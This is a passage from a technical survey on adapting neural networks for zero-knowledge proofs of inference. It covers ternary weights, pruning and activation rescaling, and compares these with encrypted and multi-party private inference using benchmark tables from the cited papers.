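Other parts of a model may need wider numbers. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides values by their root mean square. At one point in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the inputs to RMSNorm's inverse square root ranged from 0 to about 65,461. A 16-bit table covers this range in steps of almost 1, so it treated 66% of the inputs as zero, and perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. Using 24-bit tables for RMSNorm alone brought perplexity back to normal, but tables of that size slowed down the proof of GPT-2 Small.

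### Proofs of 4-bit networks

Akor, Ahakonye and colleagues, in *Towards Quantization-Native Zero-Knowledge Verification for INT4 Large Language Model Inference*, built a circuit specifically for 4-bit weights. It looks up every weight in a table of the 16 allowed values and every ReLU in a table with 256 rows. They tested it on a very small block with 8 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 8 outputs, and compared it with the general-purpose framework ezkl:

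| System | Rows in smallest table reported | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit circuit | 16 | 3.44 s | 1.95 KB |
| ezkl, 7-bit setting | 128 | 0.90 s | 19.22 KB |
| ezkl, 10-bit setting | 1,024 | 1.98 s | 19.29 KB |
| ezkl, 14-bit setting | 16,384 | 20.19 s | 19.22 KB |

The 4-bit circuit was almost six times as fast as ezkl with its largest table, but took nearly four times as long as ezkl with 128 rows. Its proofs were about a tenth of the size. The small table probably saves little because the circuit's grid has 4,096 rows anyway.

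The test block has only 256 weights, so a table with 16,384 rows accounts for most of the proof. In a real language model, the lookups would far outnumber the rows. One of the larger matrices in Qwen2.5-14B has about 71 million weights, and this circuit would need a lookup for each of them in every proof. Checking the weights once, when the provider commits to them, would avoid repeating those lookups.

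Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a response came from a particular committed model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, FlashProve produced proofs for a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses 16.15 billion of them for each token.

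FlashProve takes about as long per active parameter and token as Sable does on ordinary models with 8-bit weights, so the narrower weights bring no obvious gain. The comparison is rough because FlashProve uses a 64-bit field, hides the weights and handles shorter inputs, and the two systems ran on different graphics processors. Neither set of results includes the same model at two different weight widths.

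Nobody seems to have published timings of a complete proof for binary or ternary networks, so the case for them still rests on operation counts like the one by Li and colleagues.

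## How can a network be retrained or reshaped to suit a prover?

Rounding a finished network's weights to 8 bits usually does little harm, but rounding them to −1, 0 and 1 changes most of them a lot. Designers of ternary networks therefore usually round the weights during training, a method called quantization-aware training. Other changes, such as deleting weights or narrowing the range of values that reach the activation functions, can help a prover without retraining the network.

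### Training with rounded weights

Ordinary training changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, but a ternary weight can't change by a small amount. The gradient doesn't help either, because the rounding function's slope is zero almost everywhere.

Quantization-aware training gets around this by keeping a master weight, an ordinary floating-point number, behind each rounded one. Each training step does three things:

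1. It rounds the master weights and runs the network with the rounded ones.
2. It computes how the loss depends on the rounded weights.
3. It applies that gradient to the master weights, as if the rounding had not happened.

The third step is called the straight-through gradient, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013. After training, the network can run with only the rounded weights.

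BitNet b1.58, the ternary language model in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), divides each weight in a matrix by γ, the average absolute value of the matrix's weights, and rounds the result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. A weight therefore becomes 0 if its absolute value is below γ/2. The network then multiplies its weighted sums by γ to restore their scale.

Suppose a neuron has four weights and should output 1 for the input (1, 0.5, 2, 1):

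| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master weights | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.40 |
| Rounded weights | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Update | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.04 | |
| New master weights | 0.84 | −0.48 | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.415 |
| New rounded weights | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | |

The output before the update is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is −0.8 times its input. With a learning rate of 0.05, the third weight rises by 0.05 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.08. That takes it past γ/2, so its rounded value changes from 0 to 1. The new output is 0.415 × (1 − 0.5 + 2), or about 1.04.

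With a learning rate of 0.01, the first update would raise the third weight only to 0.196 and change none of the rounded weights. The second would raise it to 0.212, just past the threshold. Without master weights, rounding would erase every such small change before the changes could add up.

Some models are published both as packed ternary weights, for running the model, and as master weights, for training it further. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer both in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, with the master weights in bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) warns that exporting a ternary model through this format can undo most of the changes that training at a low learning rate made to the rounded weights. Near 0.2, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so a weight that has only just crossed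 a rounding threshold can be rounded back across it. A provider should therefore commit to the ternary weights it serves, because weights rounded again from a bf16 file may differ from them.

### How good are ternary language models?

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* includes a fairly well-controlled comparison with StableLM-3B, a full-precision model with 3 billion parameters. A BitNet b1.58 model trained on 2 trillion tokens, following StableLM-3B's data recipe, scored higher on all five tests. The tests covered common sense, science questions and predicting the last word of a passage. StableLM-3B's scores came from its own developers.

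Ma and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter ternary model on 4 trillion tokens. They report that it performs on par with leading open full-precision models of similar size in language understanding, mathematics, coding and conversation. Those models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ternary weights. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), which re-examines ternary language models with only 60,000 parameters, reports that how they compare depends on the shape of the baseline network.

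Ternary models have since grown much larger. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 of them from seven families:

| Family | Parameters | How the weights became ternary | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 2 billion | training from scratch | 42% |
| TriLM | 99 million to 3.9 billion | training from scratch | 39–41% |
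| BitCPM-CANN | 0.5 to 8 billion | training from scratch | 38–39% |
| ParetoQ | 125 million to 1.5 billion | quantization-aware training | 41–47% |
| Bonsai | 1.7 to 27 billion | quantization-aware training | 30–40% |
| Maple | 20 billion, 1 billion active | quantization-aware training | 41% |
| CAT-Q | 1.7 to 235 billion | conversion of finished Qwen3 models | 33–51% |

The shares of zeros in the table are well below the 90% that Li and colleagues assumed when they calculated a 45-fold gain for ternary weights in sum-check. With these shares, the gain for the same layer is about 13- to 18-fold.

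DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) is one of the newest of these models. The company says it reasons better than any other model of similar size and solves problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, though it may do worse on agentic tasks. Comparing it with a full-precision model trained on the same data would show how much the ternary weights reduce quality, but DeepGrove doesn't mention such a model in its announcement.

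Comparing models by "weight class", meaning their size in memory, can also mislead anyone interested in proofs. Maple's file is 5.31 gigabytes, which would hold only about 2.7 billion 16-bit weights, so a full-precision model of the same size has far fewer parameters than a ternary one. A prover's work depends more on the number of weights and activations than on their size in memory, so the model that performs better in such a comparison could still take longer to prove. Maple's use of only a twentieth of its parameters for each token partly offsets this, although the commitment has to cover all of them.

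Someone who already has a full-precision model can convert it to low-bit weights, but this takes substantial further training. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes experiments dividing a fixed number of tokens between ordinary training, with 8-bit floating-point numbers, and quantization-aware training. When quantization-aware training used more than 40% of the tokens, the final loss came close to that of a model trained with ternary weights from the start. At that ratio, a model already trained on 3 trillion tokens would need another 2 trillion. A check on a model with 150 million parameters supported the result, but the ratio might be different for much larger models.

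Post-training quantization takes far less compute than quantization-aware training. CAT-Q, for example, calibrates an already trained model on a small amount of text. Georganas and colleagues write that recent post-training methods have substantially narrowed the gap between the two approaches, but that post-training quantization may still lower accuracy.

None of these methods makes a whole model ternary. *LLMPi* (2025) notes that attention stays at higher precision in BitNet models. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, so ternary weights don't simplify those products.

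### Scales that depend on the input

A BitNet model's weight scale γ is fixed after training, so a proof can treat it as a constant. The activation scale depends on the input, whereas scales fixed in advance generally suit provers better. For each token, BitNet b1.58 finds the largest absolute value M among the activations and scales them so that M just fits into an 8-bit integer.

A prover that uses a fixed scale instead of one per token is proving a different network. For example, suppose the activations for one token stay between −4 and 4, while those for another reach 100. If the first token has its own scale, one integer step represents 4/127, or about 0.03, and the value 0.3 rounds to 10. If both tokens share a fixed scale that leaves room for 100, a step represents about 0.79, and 0.3 rounds to 0. *Bitnet.cpp* similarly notes that ordinary inference reproduces BitNet exactly only if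 it follows the rounding scheme used in training.

The proof can instead include the scale. The prover supplies M, shows that one activation has absolute value M and none has a larger one, and then divides every activation by M. Dividing by a fixed power of two requires only a single range check on the remainder, but dividing by M requires at least one more check per activation, because the proof must show both that the remainder isn't negative and that it is smaller than M. Solberg's prover, Sable, simplifies the division by allowing only powers of two as scales, but BitNet wasn't trained with that restriction.

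Which activations share a scale also matters. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* describes one scale per token, whereas *Bitnet.cpp* describes one per tensor, the whole block of numbers that enters a layer. These are the same when a model generates text one token at a time, because the tensor contains only one token. They differ when a prover handles a prompt and its reply in a single pass. With one scale for the whole tensor, a large value in a late token would change the rounding of values in all the earlier tokens, and the proof might no longer match what the model did when it wrote the reply. Per-token scales avoid this but require finding a maximum for every token.

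Another option is to train the network with fixed activation scales from the start, since quantization-aware training can simulate any rounding rule. Yoon and colleagues found that fixed scales nearly doubled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B at 12 bits, but they applied the scales to a finished model without retraining it. Their tests don't show how well a network would perform if it were trained with fixed scales.

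Having many weight scales can also cause trouble. The storage sizes that Georganas and colleagues list imply that Bonsai and CAT-Q models have a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. The sum of 128 products of ternary weights and 8-bit activations is at most 16,256. Multiplying this by a 16-bit scale gives up to about 1.07 billion, which fills a 31-bit field like Sable's. The prover would therefore have to rescale after every 128 products, losing much of the room for longer sums that ternary weights create. With a single scale per matrix, as in BitNet, the prover can add up the whole row before rescaling.

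### Deleting weights and narrowing ranges

In *TeleSparse*, Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson (2025) changed trained networks to make them easier to prove. They used ezkl, whose proof system, Halo2, arranges the computation in a grid. In their description, each product of a weight and an activation takes up one row. They set half of the weights to zero and deleted the corresponding rows.

One of the two pruning methods estimates how much the loss would rise without each weight, removes those with the smallest effect, and adjusts the rest to compensate. The other searches for the weights whose removal changes the layers' outputs least, removes them, and then fine-tunes the network on a sample of about 1,024 inputs.

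Deleting rows makes the circuit depend on the secret weights. Maheri and colleagues accept that the verifier can estimate the share of zeros from the size of the verification key, the data it uses to check proofs. They argue that the verifier can't tell where the zeros are, because the key contains only commitments to the grid's columns. But a verifier without the weights can't rebuild the key, so it would need some other assurance that the key describes the stated architecture.

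Their other change shrinks the lookup tables for activation functions. It uses the fact that ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for any positive c. Suppose the input to one neuron can reach 40, while the inputs to all the others stay below 5. Dividing that neuron's incoming weights and bias by 8 lowers its maximum input to 5, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 8 keeps its contribution to the next layer the same. With an outgoing weight of 0.1, for example, the neuron used to contribute up to 40 × 0.1 = 4, and now it contributes up to 5 × 0.8 = 4. The network computes the same function, but the table needs only an eighth as many rows.

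Maheri and colleagues call this teleportation. To find the factors, they add up the range of activation inputs in every layer, nudge each factor to see how the total changes, and move the factors in the direction that reduces it. In a plain ReLU network, the total can always be reduced further, because larger factors narrow the range without changing the function. Rounding sets the practical limit. After the division by 8 in the example, each rounding error in the neuron's output has eight times the effect on the next layer, and the total doesn't include this effect.

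The symmetry is only approximate for GELU. Halving an input of 6 and doubling the output gives 5.992 instead of 6.000, but for an input of 1 it gives 0.69 instead of 0.84. The search therefore also penalises changes in the network's output.

The table shows proving times and peak memory with each change alone and with both:

| Network and dataset | Original | Teleportation | Half the weights removed | Both |
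|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 564 s, 120 GB | 430 s, 73 GB | 368 s, 61 GB | 307 s, 40 GB |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 779 s, 139 GB | 757 s, 138 GB | 473 s, 85 GB | 358 s, 57 GB |

The paper's headline reductions, 67% in memory and 46% in proving time, are for ResNet-20. The network's accuracy inside the proof fell from 67.9% to 67.2%, compared with 68.7% for the original floating-point version. Teleportation alone had almost no effect on MobileNetV1, probably because the rows for that network's weights determined the size of the grid.

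The savings were smaller for Tiny-ViT, an image transformer tested on ImageNet. Maheri and colleagues had to split its proof into 24 parts. The average part fell from 1,087 to 869 seconds and from 650 to 357 gigabytes, so a complete proof would still take almost six hours if the parts ran one after another. Finding the teleportation factors took only 50 seconds.

Removing more weights brings diminishing savings in proving time. With pruning alone, the proof for ResNet-20 took 368 seconds after 50% of the weights were removed and 304 seconds after 75% were removed, and accuracy fell to 66.3%. Pruning leaves the activations in place, and their lookups may account for much of the remaining time.

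These gains also depend on the proof system. Deleting public weights saves no constraints in R1CS, and with sum-check it speeds up only the step that collapses the weight matrix.

Benno and colleagues use a simplified form of teleportation in their prover, Jolt Atlas, dividing the inputs of tanh and similar functions by 4. A separate factor for each neuron would have meant committing to new weights, so they use one factor everywhere and don't compensate for it. They argue that this has little effect because such functions are nearly flat for most inputs, and that the result is exact wherever the function is already flat. This holds only if the input is still in the flat region after the division. For example, tanh(4) is 0.999, but tanh(1) is 0.76. The difference between tanh(x) and tanh(x/4) peaks at about 0.55, near x = 1.4. At their scale of 128, this would be 70 units, somewhat more than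 the 55 they observed.

Fine-tuning might not help, because it could restore the network's old behaviour by making the preceding weights four times as large, which would also restore the old range of inputs. The training would also have to penalise large inputs, much as the methods for stabilising polynomial networks do.

### Fewer activations

*Bionetta* proposes layers that call the activation function less often. An ordinary layer with 1,000 outputs computes ReLU(Wx) and so needs 1,000 ReLUs. An encoder-decoder layer first reduces the input to a smaller number of values, say 100, applies ReLU to those, and expands the result to 1,000 outputs with a second matrix:

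y = W_D · ReLU(W_E · x)

With bit decomposition in a 254-bit field, ReLU constraints fall from 255,000 to 25,500. If the weights are public, the extra matrix adds no constraints. If they are secret and the layer also has 1,000 inputs, the products fall from 1,000,000 to 200,000, since two matrices of 1,000 × 100 replace one of 1,000 × 1,000.

The drawback is that all the information the layer extracts from its input must pass through 100 numbers. When the input and output have the same size, *Bionetta* adds the input to the output, so that information can also bypass this bottleneck. The technical report argues that a suitable architecture would lose little accuracy, but its benchmarks use standard networks and don't test this. Feed-forward blocks in transformers widen the data before the activation function instead of narrowing it.

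Networks for images need a different design, because a convolutional layer applies its activation function at every position. A layer whose output has 32 channels of 32 × 32 values applies ReLU 32,768 times, which takes about 8.4 million constraints. *Bionetta* suggests using an existing design, the squeeze-and-excitation block. It averages each channel over the whole image, passes the 32 averages through a small encoder-decoder network, and multiplies each channel by the factor the network outputs for it. If that network's hidden layer has eight neurons, the formula in *Bionetta* gives about 43,000 constraints, of which 32,768 are for the final multiplications.

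But this formula leaves out rescaling. Each of those multiplications lengthens the numbers, just as squaring does. If the prover had to rescale all 32,768 products by bit decomposition, the total would be back above 8 million.

For standard networks with public weights, *Bionetta* reports these proving times in seconds:

| Network | ezkl, server | zkml, server | Bionetta, server | Bionetta, iPhone 14 Pro |
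|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier with 2 million weights | 1,310 | 1,100 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| LeNet5 | 535 | 185 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| VGG11, reduced | 2,650 | 1,580 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| ResNet18 | 6,840 | 1,660 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 14,320 | 1,135 | 24.5 | 23.0 |

Much of the advantage comes from treating the weights as constants, which means the model can't be kept secret. zkCNN, a prover based on sum-check, was faster than Bionetta on LeNet5 and the reduced VGG11, taking 1.05 and 4.10 seconds, but its proofs were more than 40 times as large. The phone was about as fast as the server, although MobileNetV2 used 1.7 gigabytes of its memory. The prover also needs a proving key, a file specific to one set of weights, which is 2.4 gigabytes for this network.

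### Networks made of tables

Weightless networks go further and replace the multiplications with table lookups. The idea dates from the 1980s. BTHOWeN, a recent design, classifies a handwritten digit as follows:

1. It turns the brightness of each of the 784 pixels into three bits: 000 for the darkest pixels, then 001, 011 and 111. This gives 2,352 bits.
2. It shuffles the bits in a fixed order and cuts them into 84 groups of 28.
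3. For each group and each of the ten digits, it has a table of 2,048 bits. A hash function turns the group into two positions in the table, and the table votes for its digit if both positions contain a 1.
4. The digit with the most votes wins.

Training fills in the tables, largely by recording which patterns occur in examples of each digit. The network has no weights to multiply by and no ReLU. A proof needs 1,680 table lookups per image, plus hashing and vote counting.

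The tables are the main difficulty. The 840 tables contain 1.7 million bits in total, and in Halo2 a lookup table is part of the grid. In a 2023 implementation, storing 32 bits per row reduced the table to about 65,000 rows and made proving about 15 times faster, even though finding the right bit within a row took extra steps.

The network's accuracy was only about 95%. A small convolutional network proved with zkml reached 97.8% with a comparable proving time, so replacing arithmetic with tables gave no advantage on this task. Newer lookup arguments, whose running time depends much less on table size, would help weightless networks, but they also make ReLU easier to prove.

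### Data, compute and the training objective

The changes differ widely in what they require from someone who already has a trained network:

| Change | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary weights from the start | full training set | full training run |
| Ternary weights by further training | full training set or similar data | about two-thirds of the original run |
| Ternary weights by post-training quantization | small calibration set | no training run |
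| Pruning | about 1,000 samples in one method | seconds, by the developers' account |
| Teleportation | sample inputs | 50 seconds for Tiny-ViT |
| Dividing activation inputs by 4 | none | none |
| Encoder-decoder layers | full training set | new training run |
| Weightless network | full training set | new training run |

An outside auditor with a network's weights could use the methods that need little data and computing power. Only the developer, or someone with comparable data and computing power, could use the other methods on a large language model.

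Quantization-aware training minimises the ordinary loss under an imposed low-precision constraint. The teleportation search by Maheri and colleagues comes closer to minimising the work of proving, because it reduces the range of activation inputs, which determines the size of the lookup tables. But the search starts only after training, and the range is a proxy for proving time. Benno and colleagues propose, as future work, choosing their division factor to minimise proving time itself, taking into account how the prover splits large tables.

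Training a network directly for short proving times would be difficult, because small changes to the weights usually don't affect the proving time. The proving time jumps when a table doubles in size or a sum no longer fits in the field, and its gradient is zero between those jumps. A designer would need either a smooth substitute, such as a penalty on large activation inputs, or a search that tries different layer widths and measures the results. The formula in *Bionetta* gives the number of constraints from the number of activations, so a search over layer widths could compare architectures without producing any proofs.

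## Which lessons carry over from encrypted and multi-party inference?

In private inference, a client gets a prediction from a company's model without showing the company its data. Researchers redesigned networks for this purpose before they did so for proofs. ReLU is slow in both fields but for different reasons, and which redesigns are worth copying depends on those reasons.

### One square and one ReLU in three settings

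With homomorphic encryption, a client encrypts its input, a server runs the network on the encrypted data, and the client decrypts the result. In CKKS, a widely used scheme, one ciphertext holds thousands of numbers, and the server can add or multiply all of them at once. Each ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, called its depth. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (Li, Wu and Miao, 2026) uses ciphertexts with a 280-bit modulus. Each multiplication in a chain uses up 40 of those bits, and the setup allows four multiplications in a row. A procedure called bootstrapping can refresh a used-up ciphertext, but it is slow.

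A square takes one multiplication of ciphertexts and one level. The server can't compute ReLU exactly, because it can't see the sign of an encrypted number or work it out with a few additions and multiplications. Instead, it evaluates a polynomial that approximates ReLU. For inputs between −1 and 1, the best polynomial of degree d is off by about 0.14/d, so an error of 0.001 requires a degree of about 140. Each level can at most double the degree, so this polynomial takes eight levels, twice the depth of the whole network in the example.

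In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. With two parties, each secret number x is typically the sum of two random-looking shares, one for each party. To square x, they use shares of a and a², where a is a random number prepared in advance. They reveal x − a to each other, which gives away nothing about x, and apply the identity x² = (x − a)² + 2(x − a)a + a².

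Suppose x = 7, with shares 3 and 4, and a = 5, with shares 2 and 3. The shares of a² = 25 are 11 and 14. Both parties learn that x − a = 2. The first computes 4 + 4 × 2 + 11 = 23 and the second computes 4 × 3 + 14 = 26. These add up to 49, which is x². With 32-bit numbers, each party sends four bytes.

For ReLU, the parties often switch to a garbled circuit. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and gives each wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the output labels using the input labels. The other party can then work through the circuit with one label per wire, without knowing which bit the label stands for. XOR gates need no encrypted table if the two labels on every wire differ by the same secret offset, because combining the two input labels with XOR then gives the correct output label. Each AND gate needs a table of 32 bytes in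 efficient versions. With 32-bit shares, the circuit has to add the shares, replace a negative result with zero, and add a new mask so that neither party learns the output. Each step takes 31 AND gates, so one ReLU takes 93 AND gates, or about 3,000 bytes.

A prover, unlike the server or the two parties, knows every number in the network, so it can write down a number's digits and only has to prove that they are correct.

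| Setting | Square | ReLU | Rescaling after a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS | 1 level | about 8 levels, for an error of 0.001 | included in the level |
| Two parties, 32-bit shares | 8 bytes | about 3,000 bytes | little or no communication |
| Proof, 32-bit decomposition | 1 constraint | 33 constraints, including rescaling | 32 or more constraints |

The last column shows why squares help private inference more than they help proofs. In CKKS, the server rescales a ciphertext directly. Two parties can each cut the low digits off their own shares, and the result is almost always within one unit of the correct value. To rescale, a prover needs range checks, which take about as much work as the ReLU that the square was meant to replace.

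### The first encrypted networks

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) converts trained networks so that a cloud service can run them on encrypted data. On handwritten digits, it reached 99% accuracy and about 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC. It processes thousands of images at once, one in each position of the ciphertexts, so a client with a single image waits as long as a client with thousands.

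*CryptoDL* (2017) describes networks trained with low-degree polynomials that approximate ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and reports 99.52% accuracy on the same digits. *Faster CryptoNets* (2018) adds pruning and quantization, which give the weights sparse encodings and so make multiplying by them faster.

A prover can use a network like the one in CryptoNets unchanged. That network has only two square layers, few enough to avoid rescaling. Later work in private inference used deeper networks.

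### Choosing which ReLUs to replace

Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2020), in *Delphi*, combined encryption for the linear layers with two-party protocols for the activations. Most of the encrypted work happens before the client has an input:

1. For a layer with weight matrix L, the client picks a random vector r and sends it encrypted. The server picks a random s and returns Lr + s, still encrypted, and the client decrypts it.
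2. Once the client has its input x, it sends x + r. The server computes L(x + r) + s in ordinary arithmetic, which a graphics processor can do quickly.
3. The server's result minus the client's Lr + s equals Lx, so the two now hold shares of the layer's output.

According to the *DELPHI* slides, this cut the wait for a prediction from the image classifier ResNet-32 from about 82 seconds to 13 and the data exchanged from about 600 megabytes to 350.

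To reduce the remaining work on ReLU, Mishra and colleagues replaced some ReLUs with quadratic activations. Given an all-ReLU network and a minimum accuracy, their planner searches for a mixture of ReLU and quadratic layers that stays above that minimum. It trains the candidates with clipped gradients and blends in the quadratic layers gradually. On CIFAR-100, the most efficient mixture lost less than 2% accuracy, while removing the same ReLUs without replacing them lost more than 10%. Overall, predictions were 22 times faster than with Gazelle, the best earlier system, and sent about a ninth as much data.

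Mixing ReLU and square activations also helps a prover, though Delphi wasn't designed for this. ReLU's digit decomposition includes rescaling, so a ReLU can also remove the extra digits left by a square in the previous layer. The table extends the constraint counts from the section on the growth of numbers to a network that alternates between ReLUs and squares. These counts exclude the shared lookup table.

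| Pair of activations | 254-bit decomposition | 16-bit lookups | Decomposition with tight bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ReLUs | 510 | 40 | 76 |
| Two squares, rescaled once | 256 | 22 | 114 |
| One ReLU and one square | 256 | 21 | 84 |

The last column assumes, as before, 15 bits of precision and sums between −64 and 64. The alternating network needs no more constraints than the all-square network in any column, and it keeps half of its ReLUs, which should make it easier to train. It also allows more precision, with about 50 bits for weights and inputs in a 254-bit field, compared with 25 for squares rescaled every second layer. But plain ReLU with tight bounds and bit decomposition still needs the fewest constraints.

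Nobody seems to have tried this in a prover. A planner built for one would also have to account for where the square activations are, because several in a row lengthen the number that the next ReLU must decompose.

*CryptoNAS* describes a search for whole architectures with a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs. Its premise is that nonlinear operations cause most of the delay in private inference, while linear layers add almost none. Networks found this way should therefore also suit provers based on sum-check, though they would help less in R1CS with secret weights.

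### Preserving the decision instead of the activation

Approximating ReLU closely may be unnecessary if only the final classification matters. Li, Wu and Miao take a trained network with one hidden layer and, without retraining it, replace every ReLU with the same quadratic, αu² + βu + η. They choose the three coefficients so that the top-ranked class stays the same for every example in a calibration set.

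With two classes, whether such a quadratic exists is a problem in plane geometry. Let yⱼ be the input to the j-th hidden neuron and aⱼ its outgoing weight. After the replacement, the network's score is αQ + βH plus a constant, where Q is the sum of aⱼyⱼ² and H is the sum of aⱼyⱼ plus the output bias. Each example is therefore a point (Q, H), and a suitable quadratic exists exactly when a straight line separates the two classes of points. If two "yes" examples lie at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and a "no" example lies at (1, 1), no choice of coefficients can preserve all three decisions. With more than two classes, the coefficients must satisfy one linear inequality for each pair of an example and a competing class.

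These conditions usually aren't met. In 15 full training runs, only one calibration set, a two-class breast-cancer dataset, allowed a lossless quadratic. For the other 14, Li, Wu and Miao used relaxed versions of the problem that let some decisions change. On the 13 tasks with more than two classes, the quadratic network agreed with the original on 82% to 99% of new examples.

They then ran three of the networks under encryption. These networks classify products from tabular data (Otto), aircraft photographs (FGVC-Aircraft), and requests to a voice assistant (MASSIVE). For the last two, the client runs a large model that turns the photograph or text into features, and only the small classifier after it runs on encrypted data.

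| | Otto | FGVC-Aircraft | MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ReLU | 79.71% | 79.40% | 85.56% |
| Accuracy with the chosen quadratic | 76.05% | 78.25% | 85.45% |
| Accuracy with a degree-7 approximation | 71.87% | 78.75% | 85.49% |
| Accuracy with x² | 38.53% | 25.50% | 52.40% |
| Encrypted time per example, quadratic | 7.43 ms | 46.81 ms | 50.05 ms |
| Encrypted time per example, degree 7 | 9.27 ms | 78.83 ms | 58.96 ms |
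| Speedup | 1.25-fold | 1.68-fold | 1.18-fold |

The quadratic network gave the same answers encrypted and unencrypted, with no mismatches in the three tests. The claim in the paper's abstract that it matches plaintext accuracy refers to this comparison, not to the original ReLU network, which was 3.66 points more accurate on Otto.

Most of the speedup comes from the quadratic's lower depth, which allows smaller ciphertexts and so speeds up the linear layers too. On the aircraft task, the quadratic made the whole computation 32 milliseconds faster, but only 0.7 milliseconds of that came from the activation step. Other quadratic and cubic approximations were about equally fast but less accurate.

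Proofs don't have this effect. With sum-check, lowering the activation's degree from 7 to 2 shortens its messages from nine numbers to four, but doesn't change the linear layers unless it also allows a smaller field. The method would still let a prover avoid retraining, but it only works for networks with a single hidden layer. The networks tested under encryption had 256 hidden neurons. Even with full bit decomposition, their ReLUs would take about 65,000 constraints, which a prover like Bionetta handles in less than a second.

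### Transformers under encryption

Transformers contain several functions that are hard to compute on encrypted data. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on this problem. Powerformer replaces the softmax in attention with a function designed for encryption, and another system replaces it with Gaussian kernels, which requires retraining. *ENSI* instead applies a sigmoid, approximated by a polynomial, to each attention score separately, without retraining. It approximates the square root and division in RMSNorm with polynomials of degree 50 or 60, which use up 17 to 19 levels.

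Most of these substitutions are unnecessary for proving, because lookups and range checks already cover exponentials and divisions. The substitutions also reduce accuracy. In the encrypted version of BitNet b1.58 with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 71.65% to 65.89%. On two other tests it fell by 0.9 and 1.5 points. He et al. call this nearly comparable to unencrypted inference, but that description is too favorable for the PIQA result.

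ENSI uses BitNet because ternary weights remove the multiplications from its linear layers. Each ciphertext holds one column of the activation matrix, with one entry per token. If the weights for an output are 1, 0, −1 and 0, the server subtracts the third column from the first and ignores the other two. This made products with the weights six to eight times as fast as in NEXUS, an earlier system. It is essentially the saving that SpaGKR offers a sum-check prover, and it is similarly limited by everything else the computation involves. For a 2,048-token input to a model with 700 million parameters, the published breakdown adds up as follows:

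| Operation | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Products with ternary weights | 6.5 s | 0.7% |
| Attention products of two encrypted matrices | 831.1 s | 86.7% |
| Sigmoid in attention | 93.6 s | 9.8% |
| Everything else | 26.9 s | 2.8% |

If multiplying by the weights had taken eight times as long, the total time would have risen by about 5%. The shares are rough because only some of the steps ran on a graphics processor.

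The total may also leave out a large step. To save time on bootstrapping, He and colleagues refresh only one ciphertext in each RMSNorm, the one with the root mean squares, instead of all 1,536 columns of activations. But in CKKS, multiplying a fresh ciphertext by a nearly used-up one gives a nearly used-up result, and the paper doesn't explain how the activations are refreshed.

Attention is so slow under encryption because it multiplies two encrypted matrices, while in a product with the weights only one matrix is encrypted. A prover using sum-check handles both kinds of product in much the same way, so the main bottleneck of encrypted transformers is another problem that provers don't have.

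### Binary networks in garbled circuits

Multiplication is the slow operation in a garbled circuit because the number of gates it needs grows with the square of the numbers' bit length. Linear layers with 16-bit weights therefore take a lot of communication. *XONN* avoids this by making both weights and activations binary. Multiplying them then becomes an XNOR, which needs no encrypted table, and this reduced the number of gates 21-fold on average. The client and server also exchange messages a fixed number of times, however many layers the network has.

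The XONN paper reports a 1,859-fold speed advantage over CryptoNets in the wait for a single prediction. When CryptoNets has enough digits to process together, it makes 59,000 predictions an hour, or one every 0.06 seconds, while XONN takes 0.13 to 0.16 seconds per digit. XONN is therefore the better choice for a client with one image, but not obviously for a client with thousands.

After the multiplications are gone, most of the remaining work is counting how many products equal 1. The obvious method adds the bits in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, which takes 2,036 AND gates for 1,024 bits. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *FOBNN* that this method wastes space. Two bits add up to at most 2, but the sum takes two binary digits, which can hold a 3. Adding three bits at a time uses that space fully. Methods built on this idea reduce computation and communication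 by up to half, about the same reduction as from the full adders described earlier.

None of this helps a proof in a large prime field. But the circuits that XONN and FOBNN use to reduce communication should also work well for proofs over binary fields, as in Binius.

*SOTERIA* (Aggarwal, Carlson and colleagues, 2020) uses ternary weights with binary activations and leaves zero weights out of the circuit. In one convolutional layer where 27% of the weights were zero, this cut the number of gates that need a table from 589,824 to 425,558. But both parties know the circuit, so the client can see which weights are zero. The same problem arises with R1CS but not with sum-check.

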